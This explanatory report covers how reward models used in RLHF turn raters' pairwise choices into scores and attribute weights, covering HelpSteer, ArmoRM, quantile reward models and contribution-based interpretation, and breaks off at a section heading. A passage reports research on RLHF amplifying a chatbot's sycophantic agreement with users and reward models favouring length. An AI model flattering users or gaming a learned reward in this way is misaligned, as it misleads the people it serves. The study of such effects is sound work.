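# What a reward model's attribute weights reveal about the priorities of the people who rated its training data

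## Reward models, attributes and three kinds of weight

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a single score to a response to a prompt. Developers of AI chatbots train it on records of which of two responses a rater chose, then use its scores to train the chatbot, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers can break the score down into weights on properties such as correctness, safety or length. A large weight on length may mean that the raters like long answers, but some or all of it may come from the measurement, the underlying language model or the training.

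### From choices to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a rater chose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes hh-rlhf, a widely used collection of these pairs from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers typed a request to a language model, saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate part of the project, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The interface let them indicate how strong each preference was, but Anthropic left out the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal.

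To get from wins and losses to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every response to a prompt x has a score r, and the chance that a rater chooses response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

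The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 50 wins, and a difference of 2 gives about 88. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the prediction, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, or log-odds.

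Most reward models are language models with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a choice that the scores did not predict changes the parameters more. If many raters judge the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose A. The size of a score difference therefore gives information about how often raters prefer one response to the other.

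Developers then have the chatbot write responses, score them with the reward model, and use a training algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot's behaviour changes. In the textbook's formula, training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to the original.

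### Attributes and weights

An attribute is a nameable property of a response, such as correctness, safety or length. The features that a reward model computes internally have no names. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares the textbook's title, write the score as a weighted sum of such features, of which a model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 4,096. With a score of that form, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between two responses. An attribute analysis keeps the regression and replaces the thousands of unnamed features with a short list of named ones:

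log-odds that A wins = w₁ × (A's lead on attribute 1) + w₂ × (A's lead on attribute 2) + …

Each w is a weight. If correctness is scored from 0 to 4 and has a weight of 0.5, a two-point lead in correctness adds 1 to the log-odds that a response is preferred, which raises a 50% probability to 73%.

People use the word "weight" for three quantities, and treating one as another causes problems. A *rater priority* is how much a rater wants an attribute to count when it conflicts with another attribute. It is a property of the rater, and no dataset of choices contains it. A *label weight* is what a researcher estimates for an attribute from the recorded choices, without using a reward model. A *model weight* is what a researcher estimates for an attribute from a reward model's scores.

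In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) estimated label weights for the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf. They had the language model GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better fitted each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty. When two principles favoured different responses, they counted how often raters chose the response each principle favoured. They then converted these counts into one number per principle, much as chess ratings summarise wins and losses, and called it a principle priority. It is a label weight in the sense used here because it comes from choices alone.

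*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) estimated model weights by regressing a public reward model's scores on text features labelled by GPT-4 Turbo. With other features held constant, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap corresponds to an 89% probability of choosing the harmless text. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained on hh-rlhf, had a harmlessness weight of −0.85.

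### One pair, three different weights

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. Response A is "9 November 1989." Response B is three paragraphs long. It gives the same date and some Cold War background, but says that East Germany built the wall in 1951, ten years too early. The rater puts accuracy first and would reject B if she noticed the error. She does not look up the year, finds B thorough and picks it, so her label conflicts with her own priority.

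Such slips are likely in hh-rlhf. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking from them, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they often preferred responses with broken web links. Slips change a label weight noticeably only when they recur in the same direction. If raters choose the longer response in 55% of pairs that are otherwise alike, the label weight on being longer is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, even if no rater wants length to count.

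Slips of attention are only one source of such shifts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose condition while judging biases their choices in a consistent direction on certain prompts. A bias that raises the probability of choosing one response in a pair from 50% to 53% changes the fitted score difference by 0.12. That is small for one pair, but if the bias recurs across a whole class of prompts, the reward model is likely to learn it as if it were a preference.

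The reward model can also depart from the labels. Length is easier to detect than a wrong year, which takes knowledge to catch, so a model trained on these labels might score the longer response 0.6 higher on average when the labels support only 0.20. It would then predict that the longer response wins 65% of the time, compared with 55% in the data. Alternatively, a model that has learned the value of correctness from thousands of other pairs, and the wall's history from its earlier training on text, could score A above B, which would contradict the rater's label but match her priority.

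A result from Revel and colleagues fits this second possibility. GPT-4 Turbo's judgement of helpfulness and harmlessness matched the raters' choice 86% of the time where the reward model agreed with the raters both before and after its training on hh-rlhf, but only 34% of the time where it disagreed with them both times. Some of the labels in the second group may well be mistakes that two separately trained models both avoided. The two models could also share a bias that the raters lacked, and the agreement figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

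### Faithfulness and amplification

*Faithfulness* is how closely a reward model's weights match the label weights for the same attributes on the same responses. *Amplification* is a model weight larger than the label weight for the same attribute, measured on the same responses and the same scale. In the Berlin example, the model weight on length is 0.6, three times the label weight of 0.20. Both terms compare the model with the labels rather than with the raters' priorities, so a perfectly faithful model reproduces any carelessness in the raters' choices.

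Buyl and colleagues made this sort of comparison, which they call "discretion discrepancy". They computed principle weights for reward models as they had for the raters, ranked the principles by weight, and measured the share of all pairs of principles that came out in a different order. The shares were 14% and 21% for two reward models they had trained on hh-rlhf. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so the better of these models ordered about 30 pairs differently from the raters. The share was 28% for a popular downloadable model that was also trained on other data. The models therefore preserved the raters' order moderately well. Comparing rankings cannot reveal amplification, though, because doubling every weight would leave the order unchanged.

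A plain rate of disagreement is an even weaker guide. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied scored the rejected response higher in 26% of hh-rlhf pairs, but a model could have exactly the right weights and still miss many individual labels, because the choices themselves are noisy. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of tests on features such as length and style. It also found a skew towards such features in the chosen responses of the training data, and concluded that standard training magnifies subtle skews. The 39.4% alone does not establish this, since it counts conflicts and does not compare two weights on one scale.

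Other researchers use "amplification" for a later stage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses it for the increase in a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users as training pushes it towards high scores. The paper argues that this pressure can enlarge a bias but cannot create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. In this report, amplification refers to something that happens, if at all, before the reward model is finished.

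### Why infer priorities from choices

The main reason is that many datasets record only that a rater preferred B to A, not why. Rating instructions often don't supply the reasons either. For hh-rlhf, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful or harmful. Written principles also leave gaps. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a list that includes avoiding harm and respecting free speech does not fix in advance how to trade one against the other in a borderline case. The rater has to decide, and the choice is the only record of that decision. Estimating weights is an attempt to recover how raters made these trade-offs.

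Only some choices reveal a rater's priorities. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", but the rater prefers another model's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and runs to several lines. Because the preferred answer is both longer and more up to date, it is unclear which quality mattered to the rater. Buyl and colleagues found that their principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, the principles agreed or were irrelevant. Estimates of priorities therefore depend on that minority of pairs, and on GPT-4o's judgments of which response fits which principle.

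Some instructions settle conflicts between criteria. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) prints guidelines that rank following the instructions in the prompt first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Raters were told to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to pick the shorter response if two tied on everything else. A negative label weight on length in that dataset could simply mean that the raters followed the guidelines, in which case it would reflect the priorities of the people who wrote them.

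### Who rated the main datasets

The same few datasets recur throughout this research, and in some of them AI models did most or all of the rating.

- hh-rlhf: people. It holds about 160,000 pairs from US-based crowdworkers, of whom roughly 20 produced about 80% of the data.
- HelpSteer2: people. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, engaged about 1,000 US-based annotators to rate responses to 10,681 prompts for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Rated verbosity had almost no correlation with rated helpfulness (0.06).
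- UltraFeedback: an AI model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 score four responses to each of about 64,000 instructions on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
- PRISM: people, who gave feedback on responses from several different language models. The South African example comes from it.
- Skywork: mostly AI models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled about 82,000 pairs from existing sources. ArmoRM, itself a reward model that scores named attributes and combines them, labelled 73% of the pairs, and GPT-4 labelled another 10%.

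The remaining 17% of the Skywork pairs carry human annotations, but about half of these come from a safety dataset in which a fixed rule picked the winner: the refusal if the prompt was harmful, and the compliant response if it was benign. Human ratings of helpfulness decided the winner in about 9% of all the Skywork pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on a much larger successor to this set, with 26 million pairs. People verified labels in the first stage, which gathered about a million pairs, and AI models did all the labelling and filtering after that. An attribute weight from a model trained on either set mostly reflects the preferences of other models.

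## Reward models that score named attributes and combine them

Some reward models score each response on several named attributes, multiply each score by a weight and add the results, so anyone can read the weights directly from the model. How much these weights reveal about raters depends on how developers set them. In the best-known designs, developers tuned the weights on a benchmark or fitted them to recorded choices, and they imposed their own rule for verbosity.

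### Five ratings and a weighted sum

The design goes back to *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It was built to record what makes a response helpful, because a model trained only on which responses people chose can learn to favour long answers regardless of their content. About 200 US-based annotators rated each response on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how much expertise it would take to write) and verbosity (how much detail it gives). The dataset holds 37,120 rated responses.

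The researchers, not the annotators, chose the attributes. They included complexity because people tend to trust experts. They left out creativity and humour, which an earlier dataset had used, because these help with some tasks and hinder others. An annotator who valued humour could express that only through the overall helpfulness rating. When Wang and colleagues regressed helpfulness on the other four ratings, those ratings explained 73.0% of its variance. The remaining 27% must come from noise, qualities not on the list, or trade-offs that a linear formula misses.

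HelpSteer used its attribute heads for a training method called SteerLM instead of combining their scores in a weighted sum. In SteerLM, the heads label example conversations, and a chatbot then learns to write responses that match a requested set of ratings. When using the trained chatbot, the developers asked for a 4 on all five attributes. With the successor dataset, HelpSteer2, whose responses were about three times as long, they found that asking for a 2 on complexity and verbosity gave better results. The developers, not the annotators, chose these targets.

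The weighted sum arrived with the HelpSteer2 reward models. For a prompt x and a response y, each attribute head is a linear function of the language model's internal features, f(x, y):

r_k(x, y) = v_k · f(x, y)

Training adjusts the heads and the language model together to minimise the squared difference between each r_k and the annotators' rating. The reward is then a sum with fixed weights:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅

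Wang and colleagues give three sets of weights for HelpSteer2 models, two for scoring a benchmark and one for training chatbots.

| Attribute | 70-billion-parameter model, benchmark | 340-billion-parameter model, benchmark | 70-billion-parameter model, chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 |
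| Verbosity | −0.4 | −0.33 | 0 |

(The paper prints the 0.3 as "0, 3", which is almost certainly a misprint, since it would make ten weights for nine outputs.) With the weights in the first column, one extra point of verbosity lowers the reward by 0.4, and an extra half point of correctness offsets this.

### Where the fixed weights came from

Wang and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the values that worked best on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher. The annotators' ratings determined what each head predicts, but the annotators had no part in setting the weights.

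GPT-4 decided which response was better in part of RewardBench, so the benchmark is not a neutral substitute for the annotators' priorities, and weights tuned on it are tuned partly to GPT-4's preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared their best model with one from Skywork on the benchmark's hardest chat questions. The two models scored within 2.2 percentage points of each other wherever people had labelled the better response. Where GPT-4 had labelled it, NVIDIA's model trailed by 11 to 19 points, perhaps because Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

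Another reason for caution is that the weight on helpfulness is 0.65 in one of the table's models and 0.3 in the other. Both models learned from the same annotators' ratings, so the annotators cannot account for the difference. A likelier explanation is that helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so a search can move weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy.

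The weights also changed with the purpose. To train chatbots, the developers used only helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which they say best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. The same reward model therefore had a verbosity weight of −0.4 on RewardBench and 0 in chatbot training. Neither weight came from the annotators, whose verbosity and helpfulness ratings had a very slight positive correlation. A negative weight is still compatible with that correlation, because the annotators might have preferred the less wordy of two equally correct and complex responses, but the search did not test whether they did.

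The weights also have no natural unit. RewardBench counts only which response scores higher, so multiplying all five weights by ten would not change the result. In a fitted Bradley–Terry model, a correctness weight of 0.8 would mean that a one-point lead in correctness adds 0.8 to the log-odds of being chosen, but a weight of 0.8 here does not have that meaning.

### One rating against five

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to predict all five ratings and another to predict helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model, which uses no attribute weights, scored slightly higher on RewardBench (93.0 versus 92.4).

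The five-attribute model had an advantage because the developers again tuned its weights on the test itself. For each attribute they tried values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives about four million combinations. One of these puts a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on everything else, so the five-attribute model could not have scored lower than its own helpfulness head. If the helpfulness-only model's lead is real, it must come from how the two models were trained, not from a bad choice of weights. But the lead may be luck, since each score on a test of this size has a sampling error of roughly half a point. The five-attribute model also scored higher on the hardest chat questions, by 85.5 to 84.2.

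The comparison suggests that splitting the reward into named attributes did not improve accuracy on RewardBench. This result is consistent with annotators caring about attributes other than helpfulness, because helpfulness was their overall verdict and already included whatever importance they gave to correctness, clarity or brevity. A model trained on that verdict can learn the annotators' trade-offs without having explicit weights for them. The five-attribute model does have explicit weights, but the annotators did not choose them.

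The same project also compared ratings with choices. After rating two responses separately, annotators picked the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on these choices scored 91.5. Wang and colleagues then multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, m, from 1 to 3:

loss = −m × log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

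This raised the score to 92.7, close to the 93.0 for helpfulness ratings. Starting the same training from the helpfulness-only model raised it to 93.7, and extrapolating the change in parameters then raised it to 94.1, the best result on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

The gain from combining the two suggests that choices contain information that ratings lack. In 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still leaned consistently towards one response. Either the difference was too small to show on a five-point scale, or comparing the responses led them to consider other qualities. Models trained on the annotators' written reasons for their choices scored lower, at 88.4 or below.

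### ArmoRM: weights that change with the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a student needs help with a maths problem. The paper introduces ArmoRM, a reward model in which a small gating network sets new weights for every prompt.

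They began with the attribute heads. They took a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters that several of them had already helped to train as a Bradley–Terry reward model, and froze its parameters. On top they fitted 19 linear heads by minimising the squared error between each head's output and the recorded rating:

minimise the sum of (v_k · f(x, y) − rating_k)²

Most responses had ratings on only a few of the 19 attributes, and the fit skipped the missing ratings. Since f(x, y) never changes, the fit is ordinary linear regression, and it ran on a standard processor. For the same reason, a head can distinguish two kinds of response only if earlier training made f(x, y) represent them differently.

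Next came the gating network, a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input is f(x), the frozen model's representation of the prompt without any response. It produces 19 numbers z₁ to z₁₉, and a softmax function converts them into gating weights:

g_k(x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₉))

Every gating weight is positive, and together they add up to 1. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so they also share the same weights. The reward is the weighted sum

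R(x, y) = g₁(x) r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r′₁₉(x, y)

where r′ is a head's score after a correction for verbosity.

Finally, they trained the gating network on preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the language model and the heads untouched:

loss = −log σ(β × [R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)])

Training adjusts the scale factor β from a starting value of 100. β is needed because the ratings run from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to 1, so differences in R are small. With β at 100, a lead of 0.01 in R gives log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of being chosen.

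This last step derives the gating weights from recorded choices, which makes them better evidence of raters' priorities than NVIDIA's fixed weights. But the softmax prevents negative weights, so the network cannot learn that raters dislike an attribute. Because of the softmax, lowering one weight also raises the others, so the network cannot learn that all the attributes matter less for some prompts.

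ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. Accuracy rose most on the hardest chat questions, from 65.1 to 76.8, and in reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. Because ArmoRM added the heads, the gating network and new training data at once, we cannot tell from this comparison how much the prompt-dependent weights contributed.

### The people and AI models behind ArmoRM's ratings

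ArmoRM's 19 heads come from eight datasets. Wang and colleagues identify the raters for only two of them, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The other entries in the table's last column rely on the names of the datasets and heads.

| Dataset | Heads | Rated examples | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 35,000 | People |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 240,000 | GPT-4 |
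| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe | 30,000 | Probably people |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability of code | 50,000 | Probably an AI model |
| Prometheus | Overall score | 200,000 | Not named |
| Capybara | Overall quality | 15,000 | Probably an AI model |
| OpenOrca | Score from a "judge-lm" | 13,000 | Probably an AI model |
| Math-Preference | Shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head | 2,400 | Not named |

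On this reading, people supplied the ratings for six of the 19 heads and for about 65,000 (11%) of the 585,000 examples. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for all of the honesty and truthfulness heads. A large gating weight on honesty therefore means that GPT-4's honesty ratings help to predict the choices in the gating network's training data, but human raters might not have called the same responses honest.

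Two heads are called helpfulness. One predicts how NVIDIA's annotators would rate a response, and the other predicts GPT-4's rating. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the raters and the instructions differed. Adding the two weights to get "the weight on helpfulness" mixes people's standards with a language model's.

The choices that trained the gating network are just as mixed, with roughly a million pairs from ten datasets. UltraFeedback is the largest, with 340,000 pairs, while hh-rlhf's crowdworkers account for 157,000. UltraFeedback originally contained no choices, so developers create its pairs by comparing two responses' overall scores or the averages of their four attribute ratings. Averaging gives each attribute a weight of one quarter, so a network trained on pairs made this way would partly be learning a formula that a developer picked.

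### The verbosity correction

Wang and colleagues found that most of the heads' scores were highly correlated with verbosity. A weighted sum with only positive weights would pass that tendency on to the reward, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every head:

r′_k = r_k − λ_k × r_verbose

They chose each λ_k so that the corrected score r′_k had zero correlation with r_verbose across the responses in UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, this would give a simple formula:

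λ_k = covariance(r_k, r_verbose) / variance(r_verbose)

This is the slope of the line that predicts a head's score from verbosity. The idea is the same in ArmoRM, but it uses Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of values, so λ_k has to be found by trial and error.

Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. Response A scores 0.80 on helpfulness and 0.70 on verbosity, while the shorter response B scores 0.74 and 0.40. After the correction, A has 0.80 − 0.21 = 0.59 and B has 0.74 − 0.12 = 0.62. B then scores higher on helpfulness, although the head that predicts the helpfulness rating gave A the higher score.

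Writing the correction into the formula for the reward shows what happens to the weight on verbosity:

R = (g₁r₁ + … + g₁₉r₁₉) − (g₁λ₁ + … + g₁₉λ₁₉) × r_verbose

The second bracket acts as a negative weight on verbosity. The verbosity head cannot offset it, because removing that head's correlation with itself requires a λ of 1, which cancels the head. If λ were 0.3 for all the other heads and the gating network gave the verbosity head no weight, the explicit weight on verbosity would be −0.3 for every prompt, whatever the raters had chosen. This weight would offset the tendency of the other heads to rise with verbosity, so it would not mean that the model penalises long answers overall.

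ArmoRM's verbosity weight is therefore a design decision. Its developers could have aimed for a small positive correlation instead of zero, because detail sometimes improves an answer and raters are right to reward it. A correlation between helpfulness and verbosity can come from useful detail or from a bias towards long answers, and the correction removes both. The developers could also have chosen a different reference dataset, which would have produced different values of λ.

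The correction also does not guarantee that the reward is independent of length. It holds only on average across UltraFeedback, so a head's score can still rise with length on some other kind of prompt. If the raters had picked longer answers to those prompts, the gating network could learn to give such heads more weight there. Also, r_verbose predicts an annotator's verbosity rating, not a word count. Under NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2, two responses of the same length can deserve different verbosity ratings, depending on what the prompt calls for.

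### Why a small weight can decide a comparison

A gating weight shows how strongly a head's score counts for a given prompt. It does not show whether that head had anything to do with a particular result, because this also depends on how far the two responses differ. Multiplying the two gives the contribution:

contribution of attribute k = g_k(x) × [r′_k(x, A) − r′_k(x, B)]

The table works through an invented pair with three attributes.

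| Attribute | Gating weight | A's lead over B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Correctness | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.105 |

Correctness supplies 76% of A's lead despite having the smallest weight. If B had been ahead on helpfulness by 0.05, A would still have won by 0.055, because its lead on correctness would have outweighed B's lead on helpfulness, the attribute with the largest weight. Safety contributes nothing because the responses are equally safe, but its weight of 0.3 would matter a great deal if one of them contained dangerous instructions.

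The size of a weight also depends on the units of its head. Suppose the developers had put correctness on a scale twice as wide. A's lead would be 0.80 instead of 0.40, and half the weight, 0.1, would give the same contribution of 0.080. The reward difference would still be 0.105, but correctness would appear to matter half as much. In ArmoRM the weights must add up to 1, so the new weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 would become 0.56, 0.11 and 0.33. This multiplies every contribution for the prompt by the same factor, so it cannot change which response wins, and the scale factor β can offset it.

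Wang and colleagues put the attributes on a common scale by converting every rating to a number from 0 to 1. The ratings still vary more for some attributes than for others, so an attribute's influence depends partly on which responses were collected. HelpSteer's annotators gave most responses high marks for coherence, with an average of 3.3 out of 4, while the BeaverTails safety label is always either 0 or 1. If the two attributes had equal weights, safety would usually have far more influence than coherence in a dataset where half the responses are unsafe, and none in a dataset where every response is safe.

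### Replacing each score with a distribution

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) keeps ArmoRM's 19 attributes and gating method but has the heads predict quantiles instead of a single rating. A single predicted rating can hide disagreement. If half of the raters find a response excellent and half find it poor, a model trained on squared error will predict a mediocre rating that nobody gave.

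Dorka's model instead predicts 19 points along the distribution of ratings for each attribute, called quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that 5% of ratings fall below, and the model covers every step from 5% to 95%. Training uses a lopsided penalty: for the 5% quantile, predicting too low costs 0.05 per unit of error and predicting too high costs 0.95, which pushes the prediction down to the right level. The gating network then combines the attributes one quantile at a time:

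Q(τ) = g₁Q₁(τ) + … + g₁₉Q₁₉(τ)

where Q_k(τ) is attribute k's predicted value at quantile τ. The average of the combined distribution serves as the reward while the gating network is trained on preference pairs. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM on the same four categories.

The predicted spread only loosely indicates how much people disagree. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, and UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so much of the spread reflects different ratings for responses that the frozen language model represents similarly. For future work, Dorka proposes training on several raters' conflicting labels for the same response.

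The formula also hides conflicts between attributes. If a response is certain to score 0 on safety and 1 on helpfulness, and the weights are equal, every quantile of the combined distribution is 0.5, the same as for a response that scores 0.5 on both. A true mixture would have half its mass at 0 and half at 1. The gating weights thus have the same meaning as in ArmoRM. The model also reuses ArmoRM's verbosity penalties, so the earlier team's decision about length carried over to a second reward model.

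### Contribution contrast

In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested how much better contributions explain a reward model than gating weights do. They used a gated model with 20 heads, which they call experts. Each head is a linear function on top of a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters. The heads start without names and learn together with the gating network from preference pairs, without any attribute ratings. A language model then names each head by summarising what ten response pairs have in common.

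The result depends on which ten pairs it looks at. Earlier work had picked the prompts with the highest gating weights, which shows where a head is active but not what it rewards. The new method, contribution contrast (CoCo), picks the pairs with the largest absolute contribution:

c_k = | g_k(x) × [r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)] |

On data from the discussion site Reddit, ranking by gating weight in an earlier model produced descriptions such as "Asks for legal advice or information about rights and laws", which don't identify anything a rater might prefer. CoCo described one head as favouring legal answers with statute citations and practical steps, which a rater might prefer.

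The table compares three ways of ranking pairs within a single trained model on the Reddit data. Wang and colleagues ran two main tests on the pairs that each method ranked highest for a head, and averaged the results over cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 10%. The agreement test measures how often the head and the whole model prefer the same response. The removal test measures how often the model's preference changes when the head is deleted.

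| Pairs ranked by | Head agrees with model | Removing head changes preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gating weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% |

Contribution does clearly better than the other two methods on agreement, partly because a head's contribution is one of the terms in the model's total. When that term is large, the total tends to favor the same response as the head. The removal test measures influence more directly, and on that test the three methods perform almost equally, with gating weight slightly ahead.

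CoCo looks stronger against a separately trained model whose developers designed its training and interpretation around gating weights. With CoCo, agreement rose from 61.6% to 92.9% on Reddit and from 87.9% to 97.4% on a second dataset of about 700,000 mixed preference pairs. The removal rate rose from 2.2% to 7.2% on Reddit and from 0.6% to 1.3% on the second dataset. CoCo's agreement was also higher than that of two reward models built on sparse features, although one of these had higher removal rates. Five human annotators found CoCo's example sets the most coherent and its descriptions the best. Accuracy in predicting choices fell slightly, from 70.4% to 68.6% on Reddit and from 84.4% to 83.6% on the larger dataset.

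Deleting a head therefore changes the model's preference less than one time in ten, even for the pairs where that head contributes most. The other heads usually favour the same response. Some heads overlap heavily. On the larger dataset, three of the 20 received the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints". The model's weight on following a format is therefore spread over at least three heads, and any one of them alone understates its importance. Length is similarly spread across heads. One head on that dataset favours long, conversational answers over concise ones, and several others favour detailed, step-by-step explanations, which also tend to be longer.

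Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true structure behind a set of preferences, so their tests cannot show that a description of a head is complete or the only one possible. They also warn against treating the patterns as evidence of values that people share. In their own checks, they varied the strength of three extra training terms that push the heads to specialise, and agreement on Reddit ranged from 58% to 99.8%. With all three terms switched off, the heads became nearly identical, which produced the highest agreement and a removal rate of only 0.02%. The model's accuracy in predicting the raters' choices stayed between 70% and 71.4% throughout, so very different sets of heads and weights can fit the same choices about equally well.

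## What pairwise choices can and cannot identify

Collecting more pairwise choices does not always show which of several sets of weights is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Raters' priorities are not identifiable from pairwise choices alone, even when a researcher uses the right formula and fits it without error. Most of the ambiguities can be resolved, but usually only with data that preference datasets leave out.

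### Scores have no natural zero or unit

Adding the same number to both scores in a pair leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this number can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every response to a cooking prompt and subtract 3 from every response to a law prompt, and still fit the choices equally well. Choices therefore cannot identify a weight for anything that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic. A regression that compares scores across prompts may pick up these arbitrary offsets. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends fixing the zero by convention or using the scores only to compare responses.

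The unit causes more trouble. One way to arrive at the logistic formula is to imagine that a rater adds random noise to her view of the gap between A and B, and picks A if the result is above zero. The noise stands for everything that affects her choice and that the researcher left out. Logistic regression assumes that it has a variance of 3.29. If its standard deviation is really s times as large as the formula assumes, then, as Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, explains, the regression returns

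estimated weight = true weight / s

If two groups of raters have the same priorities but one chooses twice as erratically, the weights estimated from that group's choices will be half as large. The ratios between weights within each group are unaffected. A researcher can therefore still say, for example, that correctness counts twice as much as length, but cannot tell from the size of the weights whether one group cares more about correctness than the other.

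Omitted attributes shrink the weights in the same way, even if they are uncorrelated with the attributes on the list. In Mood's simulations, leaving out an unrelated variable with a weight of 2 reduced the estimate of a true weight of 1 to 0.61. Linear regression does not have this problem, so comparing weights from the two methods can make a reward model appear to amplify the raters' priorities. Suppose the raters' log-odds depend on length with a weight of 1 and on some unlisted quality with a weight of 2, and a reward model has learned exactly these weights. A logistic regression of the raters' choices on length gives a label weight of 0.61, while a linear regression of the model's score differences on length gives a model weight of 1. The model weight looks 64% larger, although the true weights are the same.

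The simplest remedy is to draw simulated choices from the model's predicted probabilities and run the same logistic regression on them as on the raters' choices. Another is to report average marginal effects, the average change in the probability of a choice per unit of an attribute. In one of Mood's examples, adding an unrelated variable raised a logistic weight from 0.63 to 1.01 but left the average marginal effect at 0.14.

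Statisticians disagree about how serious the problem is, and much depends on the question being asked. Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replied to this criticism that analysts can often compare the raw coefficients. The 0.61 correctly describes how choices vary with length across the whole dataset, and is too low only as an estimate of how length affects a single choice when everything else stays the same. That second quantity is closer to what "priority" means.

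### Correlated and badly measured attributes

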